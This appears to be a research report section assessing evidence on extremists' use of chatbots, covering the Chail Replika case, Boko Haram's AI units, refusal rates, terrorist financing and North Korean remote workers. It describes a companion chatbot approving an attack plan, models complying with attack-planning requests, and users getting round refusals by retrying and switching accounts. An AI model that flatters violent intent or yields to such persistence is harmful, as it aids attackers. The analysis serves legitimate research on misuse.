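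The clearest example of a lone attacker using a chatbot predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged about five thousand messages with a Replika companion that he called Sarai and treated as his girlfriend. He told it about his plan, and it responded with approval. Chail later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act. The chatbot mattered in his case because it gave company and admiration to an isolated man who was already dangerous, not because of any information it gave him about weapons or the castle.

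If approval can push someone towards violence, most of the tests in the earlier sections measured the wrong thing. A benchmark of single questions can't detect an influence that builds over five thousand messages, and a model could refuse every technical request while still flattering the user's sense of mission. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends that companies test their products in longer conversations that gradually escalate, and that they develop responses other than refusing or closing the account.

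The evidence that chatbots have this effect is thin. Varga concedes that the recent cases don't prove a causal pathway, and describes some of his mechanisms as extensions of existing theories to conversations with AI. He also has a commercial interest, since his company has developed a system that monitors such conversations for signs of radicalisation. Another GNET article questioned whether the evidence supported an early warning about terrorist chatbots from Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws.

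Chail may have become more determined because Sarai approved of his plan, or he may equally have spent so long with Sarai because he was already fixated and it didn't object. The messages would look much the same either way. Research on persuasion gives some reason to favour the second explanation, because people tend to filter what they read through their existing beliefs and the people around them. However, that research mostly concerns media messages, and a chatbot companion that replies to everything a person writes may affect them differently from a newspaper or a propaganda video.

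A chatbot might also talk some people out of an attack by recognising violent intent and urging them to get help. Claude responded in this way to most of CCDH's requests. Collections of plots can include people whom a chatbot encouraged, but they would almost never include people it deterred, because there would be no attack and probably no arrest.

### What case records leave out

An attacker's chats usually become public only after an arrest or an attack, once police have searched a phone or obtained records from a company. A provider may notice the chats sooner, as OpenAI did months before the 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, but other people rarely hear about it at the time. Court cases then take months or years. A list compiled in October 2026 therefore mostly covers the models people used in 2025 and early 2026 and how they used them, and it will leave out some plots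 from that period that haven't yet reached court.

Varga argues, correctly, that the people whose job is to spot extremists could not see the chatbot conversations in nearly all these cases. But the attackers themselves did not always go unnoticed. The boy in Pirkkala allegedly shared his manifesto with other people, and many plotters accidentally revealed something. Someone who told nobody and ran an open-weight model on his own computer would be the hardest to detect. If he gave up his plan, or destroyed the computer before carrying it out, nobody would count his use of AI. The known cases may therefore over-represent careless people, who are also the least likely to have made good use of the advice.

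The records are also selective. Police and prosecutors tend to publish the most incriminating questions, because those show intent. They have less reason to publish the answers, and good reason to withhold any that would help another attacker. As a result, outsiders usually learn that a person asked about explosives, but not whether the chatbot refused, gave general safety advice or explained something he had misunderstood. To judge uplift, researchers would want to compare the answers with the attacker's earlier searches and with his plan before and after he used the chatbot.

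Most people who ask a chatbot about explosives, massacres or police methods are students, novelists, worried parents or just curious. If a million people asked such questions in a year and 20 of them later attempted an attack, only one in 50,000 would be an attacker. In the other 49,999 cases, the same sort of conversation that looks like an obvious step towards violence in a court document would not have led to an attack.

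Researchers would need those other conversations to measure an effect. They could compare similarly angry or isolated people who did and did not discuss violence with a chatbot, and count how many in each group went on to plan an attack. Attacks are so rare that even a very large study might contain none, so researchers would probably have to measure something milder, such as whether people became more or less willing to justify violence over several months. Varga calls for research that follows people forward in time, since almost everything known so far comes from working backwards from an attack.

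## Do organised armed groups use language models in their operations?

Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, say that the group routinely uses language models in its operations. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy asked people who had been in its camps how the group uses chatbots in its fighting, and published her study on 10 July 2026. Until then, experts had mostly inferred such groups' use of AI from traces on forums and messaging channels, and believed it was largely for propaganda and recruitment, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

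### The interviews and their dates

Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s and later split into rival factions, Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS) and the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people.

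Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She told France 24 that it is hard to get people to talk about this subject, and that they talked to her because she had worked on the group for almost a decade and built up trust. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots, so these were the right people to ask about them. They are a poor sample for estimating how much of the group's activity involved AI, however, because other former members might have known nothing about it.

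Accounts of the study disagree about when the interviews took place, and the dates determine which models the members could have used. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, says she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the same years. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, and France 24 puts the last ones in mid-2025. Juelich's own dates should settle the question. Small Wars Journal probably mistook the period she asked about for the interview dates. ASIS International says the AI use in the study is mostly from 2024, and ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the group that year. Some must have left later or stayed in contact, because the training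 sessions they described continued into 2025.

The study is therefore mainly about the chatbots of 2024, when GPT-4o was one of OpenAI's main models. GPT-4o still readily complied with requests for attack plans in Anthropic's 2025 tests, so trained users plausibly got help from it a year earlier. Those models are now several generations old, and the testimony can't show whether the products of late 2026 would refuse the same requests, or how much more useful their answers would be if they didn't.

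### Units, trainers and accounts

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All six are consumer services, and the factions used them through ordinary accounts and paid subscriptions. CSIS expects terrorist organisations in general to rely on commercial models and open-source tools instead of developing advanced systems of their own.

Both factions set up specialist AI units of five to 20 people, who worked behind the front line. Members put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. Lower-ranking fighters passed their questions up and received answers back. According to Small Wars Journal, leaders restricted access to trusted operators to keep oversight. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich telling the news agency AFP that the factions had "really institutionalised"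 the use of AI, as opposed to a few individual commanders becoming aware of it.

A lone attacker's knowledge of how to use a chatbot is usually lost when he dies or goes to prison. Juelich considers a unit's capability more durable because a unit with shared accounts and trained staff can keep working after losing a member. But sending questions through an intermediary takes time, and a unit member who wasn't at the scene may describe the problem badly or misunderstand the answer.

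The skills came partly from abroad. Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives with links to the Islamic State led repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the trainers used laptops with encryption software, and HSToday adds that they set up accounts and gave help afterwards. Former JAS members also described training, but through different jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups through the channels they already used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

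### What the members used it for

The former members said that before attacks, they asked chatbots for help identifying captured military equipment, fixing weapons that didn't work, improving explosives and planning the operation. During an attack, they might get advice from a chatbot on changing tactics, and afterwards they used it to review what had gone wrong. They also asked about logistics and about keeping their activities secret. One said that whenever people "did not have a clear understanding of something, they would ask the AI."

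The use described sounds much like how an office uses a chatbot. Many of the requests, such as those about repairing vehicles, were dual-use, but those about explosives and attacks were not.

The interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives, fewer casualties in their own ranks and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. A former fighter told Juelich that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense. Some other interviewees said AI had helped them make better armed drones.

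*Incident 1624* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes ISWAP fighters on motorcycles who failed to take a Nigerian military base because of the trenches around it. Their commanders then reportedly consulted a chatbot about crossing the trenches. Eighteen fighters reportedly died practising the crossing and eight mastered it, after which a new assault got across. The database provisionally matches the episode with an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian news report from the time describes motorcycles crossing trenches there.

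This match supports the claim that such an assault happened, but not that a chatbot was involved, because the news report doesn't mention AI. The episode also wasn't clearly a success. More than two fighters died for each one who learned the manoeuvre, and the news report describes the state governor praising the army for a "decisive defeat" of the attackers. If the database has matched the right battle, the fighters crossed the trenches and then lost. Another former fighter told Juelich that AI gives accuracy, whereas "trial and error can kill you", but the fighters in this case evidently still needed a lot of trial and error.

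### How much credit does the chatbot deserve?

Testimony from people who gave the orders or worked with the tools is better evidence that a group used AI than what is public in most lone-attacker cases, which is often only a police summary of a few questions. Former members of the two factions gave similar accounts even though the factions are rivals and learned from different contacts, so a shared invention is unlikely. Some of the details, such as the deaths in training, are also unflattering. It is reasonable to accept that both factions used commercial chatbots for military purposes and assigned people to the job.

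The claims about results are much less reliable. Many interviewees were recalling exchanges at least a year old, some of which were probably typed by someone else. A former commander may exaggerate to seem important or to interest a researcher studying AI. He may also say an idea came from a model to avoid responsibility for it. Without the chat logs, nobody can check what a model answered or ask an expert whether the answer was correct.

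Even a truthful witness could give the chatbot too much credit. The people who taught ISWAP to use AI belonged to a network that also passes on weapons skills, so their own expertise may account for part of any improvement in the faction's explosives after their visits. Experience may account for some of it too. A commander who has just lost 60 of his 200 fighters has good reason to try smaller units, whatever a chatbot advises. Ndagi writes in *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says* that fighters also used action films to sharpen their tactics, so chatbots weren't their only source of ideas.

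Juelich also had no control group. She could only ask people what had changed in the group over time, and their answers don't show what it would have done in the same months without chatbots.

HSToday reports that Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some accounts of the study are less careful. ASIS International writes that the findings indicate an uplift, and quotes the report on complex operations that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". That phrase compares several improvements with one, so it doesn't show what the group could have done without AI. Small Wars Journal concludes that AI is "automating operational planning", but the interviewees describe people asking questions and commanders deciding what to do with the answers, and they describe nothing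 like an AI agent running an operation.

If the advice was good, Boko Haram was better placed to use it than most lone attackers, because it already had weapons, experienced fighters and places to practise. It also attacks repeatedly, so a small improvement adds up. For a hypothetical group that carries out 100 raids a year, raising the success rate from 40% to 44% would mean four more successful raids every year. The same improvement would be almost impossible to notice for someone who attacks once. But a chatbot can't add much to what experienced fighters know about the things they do every week, so the gains were probably largest on unfamiliar problems, such as a captured weapon that nobody in the camp had used before.

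### Refusals and the companies' reply

The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but the former members described these refusals as manageable. Selected users had learned ways around the restrictions, could ask the foreign trainers for help, and switched accounts or products when one stopped being useful.

Access to several products makes a high refusal rate less of an obstacle. Suppose that each of six chatbots refuses a particular request 80% of the time, and that their decisions are independent. The probability that at least one of them answers is

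1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

The real figure could be lower, because companies train their models in similar ways and a request that one model refuses will often fail with the others too. It could also be higher, because users can try again. The answers may still be wrong, and people who collect them from six chatbots need a way to choose between them.

ASIS International reports that AI companies told *The New York Times* their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024. The study did not test whether the same tactics would work against newer safeguards, so it provides no evidence against this claim. ASIS International calls the claim debatable, citing, among other things, a Future of Life Institute assessment that the major companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. The assessment is indirect evidence at best, because a company's models can get better at refusing even while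 it weakens its published commitments.

GAO's covert tests are more relevant because in spring 2026 its investigators got an attack plan from each of the four products they tried, all of which the former members had named. Like the AI units, the investigators kept trying after refusals. Since 2024, the companies may well have made getting such a plan slower and harder, but it was still possible when GAO tested.

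Juelich wants companies to test their systems against trained groups "that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back." The large studies of 2026 did not quite do this, since Tech Against Terrorism put each question to a model once and GAO tested each product once. A more realistic test would have a team share what it learned over several months and replace any account it lost. The most useful result might be how long the provider took to realise that the accounts belonged to the same team.

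Closing the gap in safeguards would require action in both China and the United States, because DeepSeek is Chinese and the other five products are American. Chow reports that the study prompted calls for the two countries to act together against terrorist misuse. If only American companies improved their safeguards, a group with subscriptions to several services could put more of its questions to DeepSeek.

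### What the online channels show

Researchers who monitor the Islamic State and al-Qaeda online mostly see what supporters want others to see. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes a video that a pro-Islamic State account released in March 2025, in which an AI-generated presenter gave instructions for making a bomb. The centre treats it as an example of AI helping to facilitate attacks, although the instructions themselves could have come from an old manual. A video like this may reach more people than a document would, without telling them anything new.

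*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that followers of extremist groups regularly ask one another how AI can help them plan attacks. Their questions show interest and perhaps inexperience, since someone who already used a chatbot for this purpose would have less need to ask. The questions don't show that the people asking have any means of carrying out an attack.

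In a 2025 report, the Middle East Media Research Institute declared a "new era of terrorism", citing apps such as ChatGPT. Monitoring supporters' posts is a good way to track which tools they recommend and how their propaganda is changing. But a new era of terrorism would also have to show up in attacks, and the posts are weak evidence of how attacks are changing.

The interviews and the online channels differ most on how organised the use is. In September 2025, Wells called terrorists' use of generative AI largely ad hoc. By then, if Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP had been receiving training for about two years and both factions had permanent AI units. Wells could hardly have known, because the factions had good reason to hide the units. Propaganda works only if people see it, so online monitoring will tend to find it more readily than a group's other uses of AI.

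Posts and interviews also concern different people. A supporter in Europe who posts in a channel may never have met a member of the Islamic State, and he has no commander to pass a question to. His use of chatbots can be ad hoc even while a faction in Nigeria runs a unit with subscriptions and a training programme. Posts have dates and fixed wording, so researchers can return to them and count them. Interviews can reveal what a group never posts, but they depend on memory, and Juelich's cover a single movement.

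Different methods sometimes produce similar findings. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University who has also studied jihadist groups' use of AI, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) summarises his view that AI is a "force multiplier", meaning it makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism.

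### Quick to adopt, conventional in use

In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke object that terrorism researchers habitually portray violent extremists as "swift and skilled adopters" of new technology. They call this technological determinism, the assumption that if a tool exists, its effects will follow. A more cautious view, which analysts and officials also expressed to *The New York Times*, is that terrorist groups adopt technology selectively and for practical reasons.

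The Islamic State's record fits this view fairly well. By 2017 it was using modified drones against Iraqi and American forces, which was early for an armed group. But drones were immediately useful on the battlefield, and adopting them doesn't show that the group could master new technology in general.

Juelich's findings count against part of the cautious view. She told AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", and her dates support the claim about speed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the former members say Islamic State's first training took place around 2023. A large company would not have seemed slow if it had set up a specialist team and begun training its managers within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

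Although some former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties, the group's use of AI remained conventional. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* also describes a group using AI to improve capabilities it already had. CSIS predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and a faction that repairs captured weapons more quickly and sends fewer men to each attack fits that description. This is compatible with groups adopting technology selectively, but selective adoption can still be quick. A chatbot is cheap, needs no engineering and is useful from the first day, so it is the sort of technology a practical organisation would adopt early.

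AI also seems to have changed Boko Haram less than earlier technologies changed other groups. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, digital technology from the 1990s onwards enabled loose networks to replace closely knit terrorist organisations. Boko Haram's leaders instead fitted chatbots into their existing hierarchy, deciding who could use them and passing the answers down through commanders. This arrangement may not last if fighters can get the same help on their own phones.

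It is also unclear how far the practice has spread. ASIS International quotes the study's conclusion that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State, because the organisation shares technical skills across its provinces. This inference is sensible because the trainers came from outside Nigeria and would have had little reason to visit only one affiliate. But the study also describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable armed groups, so other affiliates may have received the same lessons and made less use of them. Interviews with former members of those affiliates or the contents of a captured laptop could test this.

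## Have language models raised money for violent groups?

There is little public evidence that a language model has raised money for a terrorist group. There is stronger evidence that AI has helped fraudsters, and that language models have helped North Korean workers earn wages that support their government's weapons programmes. Most plots in Europe have cost less than a decent second-hand car, and whether help with fundraising would lead to more attacks depends partly on whether attackers lack money.

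### What attacks cost

In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Oftedal (2015) used court documents and news reports to estimate how 40 jihadist cells raised and spent money for plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because police stopped it early | 3 |
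| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Thirty of the 40 therefore spent less than $10,000. The estimates are somewhat low, because Oftedal left out the plotters' living costs and, for plots that police stopped, counted only what the cell had already spent. Some cells had also trained in camps that larger organisations paid for. But she chose the best-documented of 110 known cells, which tended to be more serious. Many of the others probably spent even less.

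The three most expensive plots were a bombing campaign in France in 1995 and 1996, a plan to attack Strasbourg's Christmas market in 2000, and the Madrid train bombings of 2004. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost far more. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, estimated that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000. They had to support 19 hijackers, some of whom lived in the United States for more than a year and trained as pilots.

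An attack can kill many people without a budget of that size. Alexe (2026), in the GNET article *Agentic Smurfing*, reports that about $2,000 in cryptocurrency helped finance the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, which killed more than 140 people. The full cost must have been higher, but the figure suggests that such an attack may need little outside money.

Lone attackers usually pay for everything themselves. *A New Normal* (Reimer and Redhead, 2021), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reviewed 106 European cases from 2015 to 2020 involving largely self-directed individuals or small cells. Their money came mainly from wages, loans, state benefits and petty crime. One man sold his car for €3,000 before the 2016 attack in Nice. The study also cites earlier research on 55 lone attackers in Europe and North America, only 13% of whom had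 tried to get money from anyone else.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reached a similar conclusion from much broader evidence. Its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025), which drew on submissions from more than 80 delegations, found that individuals and small cells without ties to a larger organisation "face minimal financial needs", and that lone attackers sometimes use things they already own. A model's help with fundraising is therefore of little use to an attacker who has a salary and plans to use a kitchen knife.

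### When money runs short

Some attackers struggle to pay for even cheap plots. In almost a third of Oftedal's cases, the cell or one of its members was short of money. A member of a cell in Denmark said in an intercepted phone call that "the problem is we need more money". Another man said he had agreed to join a plot against an airliner only because al-Qaeda paid for a ticket he couldn't afford. Oftedal warns that some defendants may have exaggerated their poverty to excuse what they did.

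None of the three plots that cost more than $20,000 was entirely self-financed, whereas six of the seven that cost under $1,000 were. Oftedal thinks this is both because cells with ambitious plans look for outside money and because outside money makes cells more ambitious. If outside money does have that effect, a model that helped a cell raise $20,000 could lead it to attempt a larger attack.

A larger attempt would not necessarily succeed. Of the cells that financed themselves entirely, 53% carried out their attacks, compared with 21% of those that received outside support. The self-financed cells tended to be smaller, and each extra member or contact abroad is another person the police might be watching, so the money itself probably didn't cause the failures. Raising money with a model could avoid the contact abroad, but it would involve donors or fraud victims, who could go to the police.

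Violent organisations have costs even when they are not attacking anyone. FATF lists propaganda, recruitment, fighters' pay, training, weapons and support for the families of dead or imprisoned members. The 9/11 Commission reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the 2001 attacks. Even at the higher estimate of $500,000, the plot cost less than 2% of that.

But many of these organisations have income that doesn't depend on persuasive writing. Groups that control territory can tax residents, and others rely on kidnapping, smuggling or natural resources. Better fundraising letters would make little difference to a group like ISWAP, one of the two Boko Haram factions with AI units. It raises enough that an Islamic State regional office reportedly takes half of its funds to share among smaller branches.

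Language models might make more difference to the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, ISIL-K. It belongs to a part of the network that controls no significant territory and increasingly relies on outside funding. The group asks for donations in every issue of its monthly magazine and publishes in at least nine languages. Alexe puts its cryptocurrency income at $25,000 to $100,000 a month. A language model translates well and costs almost nothing, so a group with readers in many countries and few paid staff could plausibly raise more by using one.

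Extra money would therefore matter most to organisations that depend on donations and to the few cells whose plans cost more than their members earn, categories that exclude most lone attackers.

### Appeals to donors

In February 2026, RUSI published *AI-Age Terrorist Financing* (Blazakis, 2026), a briefing on what language models might add to terrorist fundraising. It separates direct misuse, such as writing appeals to donors, from indirect misuse, which includes using AI to commit fraud, steal money or hide where it came from. Blazakis, who directs a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California, based the briefing mainly on published research and news reports.

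He argues for taking direct misuse seriously by comparing it with marketing. Charities, companies and violent movements all need a recognisable name, an emotional story and signs that they can be trusted. Good marketing used to require skilled people, but a language model can write a different appeal for each audience in minutes. It can also invent testimonials or a plausible history for a fake charity.

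This argument is convincing about costs but less so about income. The amount that an appeal raises can be written as

money raised = people reached × share who give × average gift

If an appeal reaches 100,000 people and one in a thousand gives an average of $20, it raises $2,000. If a language model improves the wording enough to double the share who give, the appeal raises another $2,000, which might pay for a lone attacker's plot but not for a year of an organisation's propaganda. To raise much more, the group would have to reach more people, and it would then depend on platforms to keep its accounts up and on payment companies to let donations through.

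Events outside a group's control can affect its fundraising more than the quality of its appeals. Alexe reports that GazaNow, a fundraising organisation linked to Hamas, received nearly $4.5 million in cryptocurrency after the attack of 7 October 2023. After American and British sanctions, it was still receiving donations, but only in the tens of thousands of dollars. The war and the sanctions probably affected donations more than the wording of any appeal did, so a fluent writer would have helped only a little.

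No public experiment appears to have tested whether appeals for violent groups raise more money when a language model helps write them. Researchers could ethically run a similar experiment with real charities, but people who give to a well-known charity may respond to different things than people who support an armed group. The persuasion studies in earlier sections don't fill this gap, because people can agree with a message without donating.

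### Two prompts and six refusals

Blazakis also compared three providers' policies on terrorism and illicit finance. Google's was the most specific and named the American laws on money laundering and sanctions that users must obey. OpenAI used broad categories of forbidden activity. Anthropic combined general terms with a detailed usage policy, and reserved the right to report users who tried to get around its controls. The versions for Britain and the European Union differed mainly because of data protection law.

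A more detailed policy may help a company's staff decide whether to close an account, but it doesn't make the model better at spotting the user. To check whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude followed their policies, Blazakis asked each one openly for material to promote Hamas's financial needs, and asked for help with laundering drug money, supposedly for a novel. All three models refused both requests.

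He calls the result modest reassurance, and says that two basic prompts can't represent what a capable adversary would try. Six refusals are also too few to rule out frequent compliance. If models complied with a third of such requests, and each response were independent, six refusals in a row would still happen about 9% of the time. The second prompt was about drug money, so the test of terrorist fundraising consisted of only one question to each of three models.

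Both requests named the criminal activity, so a model could refuse them by recognising a few words. More requests this blunt would not have helped much. Blazakis expects real fundraisers to pose as aid organisations, cultural projects or influencers. A fake charity might ask a model to write an appeal to rebuild a damaged school, a dual-use request because an honest charity would ask for the same thing.

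The evidence that distinguishes the two charities is usually in bank records, a charity regulator's files or the history of the people involved. Blazakis therefore recommends more cooperation between AI companies, banks and governments. He also suggests that AI companies mark generated content so that other platforms can trace it, although a fundraiser could use a model whose developer doesn't mark its content.

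The results also apply only to the three companies' own products. Someone who can run an open-weight model with its refusals removed doesn't need to pose as a charity to get a fundraising appeal written, though the group would still have to deceive donors and a bank.

Blazakis reviewed the literature and concluded that confirmed public examples of AI being used directly for terrorist financing "remain limited". He presents his recommendations as preparation for a threat that may grow. The closest example in his briefing is AI-generated news broadcasts by Islamic State supporters, who praised the technology for making propaganda faster and cheaper. Propaganda can bring in donations, but the briefing does not trace any money to these broadcasts, and Blazakis says they don't prove that AI-enabled terrorist financing is widespread.

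### Recorded cases and forecasts

Official reports on AI and illicit finance often describe both crimes that have happened and crimes that could happen. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) is a horizon scan, a survey of risks that may be coming. (A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or recording that imitates a real person.) Its first half reports cases that national authorities shared with FATF.

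In the largest case, criminals held a video conference with imitations of a company's senior executives and persuaded its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. The authorities later froze part of the money. Police in the same jurisdiction uncovered a call centre that lured people into fake romances and then fraudulent investments. In another country, fraudsters imitated well-known presenters in a fake news broadcast to promote shares in a fraudulent company.

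These cases show that AI-assisted fraud can bring in large sums, but FATF doesn't connect any of them to terrorism. The fraudsters mainly used imitations of faces and voices, which come from different kinds of AI than the language models behind chatbots. A language model could have written the scripts or the messages to victims, but FATF doesn't say that one did.

The second half of the scan is about the future. FATF lists money laundering run entirely by AI agents as a "potential" risk and says criminals "could" deploy such agents at scale. It says several of its four scenarios draw on real cases, but doesn't identify which ones or which details are real. Some criminals may already be using agents in this way, but readers can't treat any single scenario as a recorded case or assume that it involved terrorists.

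FATF's longer 2025 report likewise discusses AI among the trends it expects. It warns that terrorists might use AI to tailor propaganda to young people, and that banks should watch for better forged documents. The scarcity of evidence from so many governments may mean that the practice is uncommon, but cases may also have gone undetected. Countries that struggle to prove who sent money are unlikely to find out whether a chatbot wrote the appeal, and FATF found that 69% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing.

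FATF's *Detecting and Disrupting Terrorist Financing Activity* (June 2026) covers social media, messaging apps and streaming platforms. It describes false humanitarian appeals, donations during live broadcasts, and fundraising that exploits public attention to a war or disaster. It mentions AI only in passing, as a way to amplify content or build trust with an audience, and the public version contains no case in which AI raised the money.

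Fewer than 30% of the contributing jurisdictions had covered this kind of fundraising in their national risk assessments, so many governments have barely examined it, with or without AI. FATF (2026) also says that only public authorities can see the case studies, some of which may involve language models. The published evidence is thin, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence governments hold.

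### Fraud as a source of funds

Attackers used fraud to raise money before chatbots existed. Reimer and Redhead report that Amedy Coulibaly, who carried out shootings in and around Paris in January 2015, partly funded them with a €6,000 loan obtained with false documents. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, funded his attacks with savings that came partly from selling fake diplomas online. ICCT (2017) estimated that petty crime had helped to pay for up to 40% of terrorist plots in Europe. Oftedal put the share of cells that raised money through crime at 38%.

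If AI makes fraud easier, terrorists could benefit along with other criminals. The $25 million from the false video conference was about 50 times the Commission's higher estimate of what the 2001 attacks cost, and would equal at least 20 years of ISIL-K's estimated income in cryptocurrency. FATF expects terrorist financing through online fraud to grow as online fraud grows. This forecast is reasonable, since the same methods can work for criminals with or without a political cause.

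Several things could still keep attackers from raising money through large-scale fraud. It probably takes a team, preparation and a way to keep the authorities from freezing the money. A lone attacker who needs $3,000 would find it easier to save or borrow it, and fraud would give the police another reason to look for him. An established group may have enough people, but it may also have a safer income from extortion. Small networks with some criminal experience and few other ways to raise money are the most likely to try it.

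Even if investigators traced the proceeds of an AI-assisted fraud to a terrorist group, only some of the money would be due to the AI. Romance scams were already profitable when people wrote every message themselves. A language model lets a scammer write in the victim's language and keep up more conversations at once. If a scammer went from ten conversations to 30 by using a model, and the same share of victims paid the same amounts, income would triple, and two-thirds of the new total would be due to the model. That share would be smaller if banks stopped more of the payments or victims became more suspicious.

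Scale matters much more in raising money through fraud than in planning an attack, because a fraudster can profit from every additional victim, while an attacker needs one workable plan and gains little from more. Even a mediocre model is therefore useful to a fraudster if it is cheap and can run continuously. Mistakes also matter less in fraud, because a clumsy message to one victim does the fraudster almost no harm, while a mistake in an attack plan may ruin the only attempt.

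### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea is the best-documented case of language models helping people earn money for a violent purpose, although the money goes to a state with a weapons programme and not to a terrorist group. For years, the government has sent technology workers into remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They do the work they are hired for, and the government takes much of their pay. A United Nations panel reported in 2024 that the workers earned an estimated $250 million to $600 million a year. American officials say the income supports North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

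In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that North Korean workers had been using Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies. They used it to present convincing professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and do the work once hired. According to Anthropic, some of them could not otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that it had banned accounts whose behaviour resembled this scheme.

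This evidence is stronger than most public evidence on terrorist fundraising because the provider could see what the workers asked the model to do. It also comes closer to showing uplift. In the lone-attacker cases, the public usually knows what someone asked but not whether the answer helped. Here, a person who can't program held a programming job, and he probably could not have done so without the model or another person doing much of the work.

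However, the scheme doesn't depend on language models. In July 2025, an American court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean workers pose as US residents. The operation placed workers at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million between late 2020 and late 2023. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the workers had no such chatbot for about the first two of those three years.

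Models seem to have changed who can do the job. Anthropic explained that North Korea used to train its workers for years, which limited how many it could send. Suppose, for illustration, that models let the government place 1,000 untrained people in jobs that each bring in $50,000 a year. The government would gain $50 million a year if these were additional jobs, but would save only the cost of training if trained workers would otherwise have taken them. Anthropic's disclosure supports the claim that untrained people are holding such jobs, but not an estimate of how much extra money has reached the weapons programme.

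Refusals would not stop the workers either, because they mostly need dual-use help with programming and office English. Anthropic had to recognise the users from other evidence, which is a matter of how providers detect and report misuse.

A terrorist organisation could try to copy the scheme, but few armed groups have North Korea's full-time workers or its network of helpers abroad. It would be much simpler for a sympathiser with a legal right to work to use a chatbot in an ordinary job, earn a little more and give some of the money to the group. Salaries and savings were already the most common source of money in Oftedal's study. A model's contribution to such income would be almost impossible to identify or prevent.

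Warnings about what states will do next go further than the disclosed cases. *Algorithms of evasion* (Arnold, 2026), another RUSI paper, describes a shift from AI helping people evade sanctions to AI evading them by itself, particularly for North Korea and Iran. In the known remote-worker cases, AI was helping people, who applied for the jobs, attended the interviews and asked the model for help.

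### Are agents already laundering money for extremists?

Alexe makes the stronger claim that by late 2025, ISIL-K and fundraising networks linked to Hamas had begun adopting "more automated, high-frequency laundering patterns". According to her article's subtitle, autonomous AI laundering is outpacing the systems meant to detect terrorist financing. If she is right, terrorist financing already involves agents, which FATF lists as a potential risk.

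The article supports this mostly with evidence about cryptocurrency in general. It cites estimates that criminals laundered more than $21.8 billion in 2025 by moving money between cryptocurrency networks, and that addresses linked to illicit activity received at least $154 billion that year. Both estimates cover every kind of crime and sanctions evasion, and neither shows how much of the money belonged to terrorists or whether AI moved any of it.

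TRM Labs, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, identified hundreds of payments linked to ISIL-K over about a year, ranging from $100 to $15,000. In March 2025, the US Justice Department seized about $200,000 from a fundraising network linked to Hamas. Both findings are good evidence that the groups use cryptocurrency. But even 900 payments a year would be only two or three a day, which one person could manage by hand without an AI agent. The true number could be higher, because TRM may have found only some of the payments.

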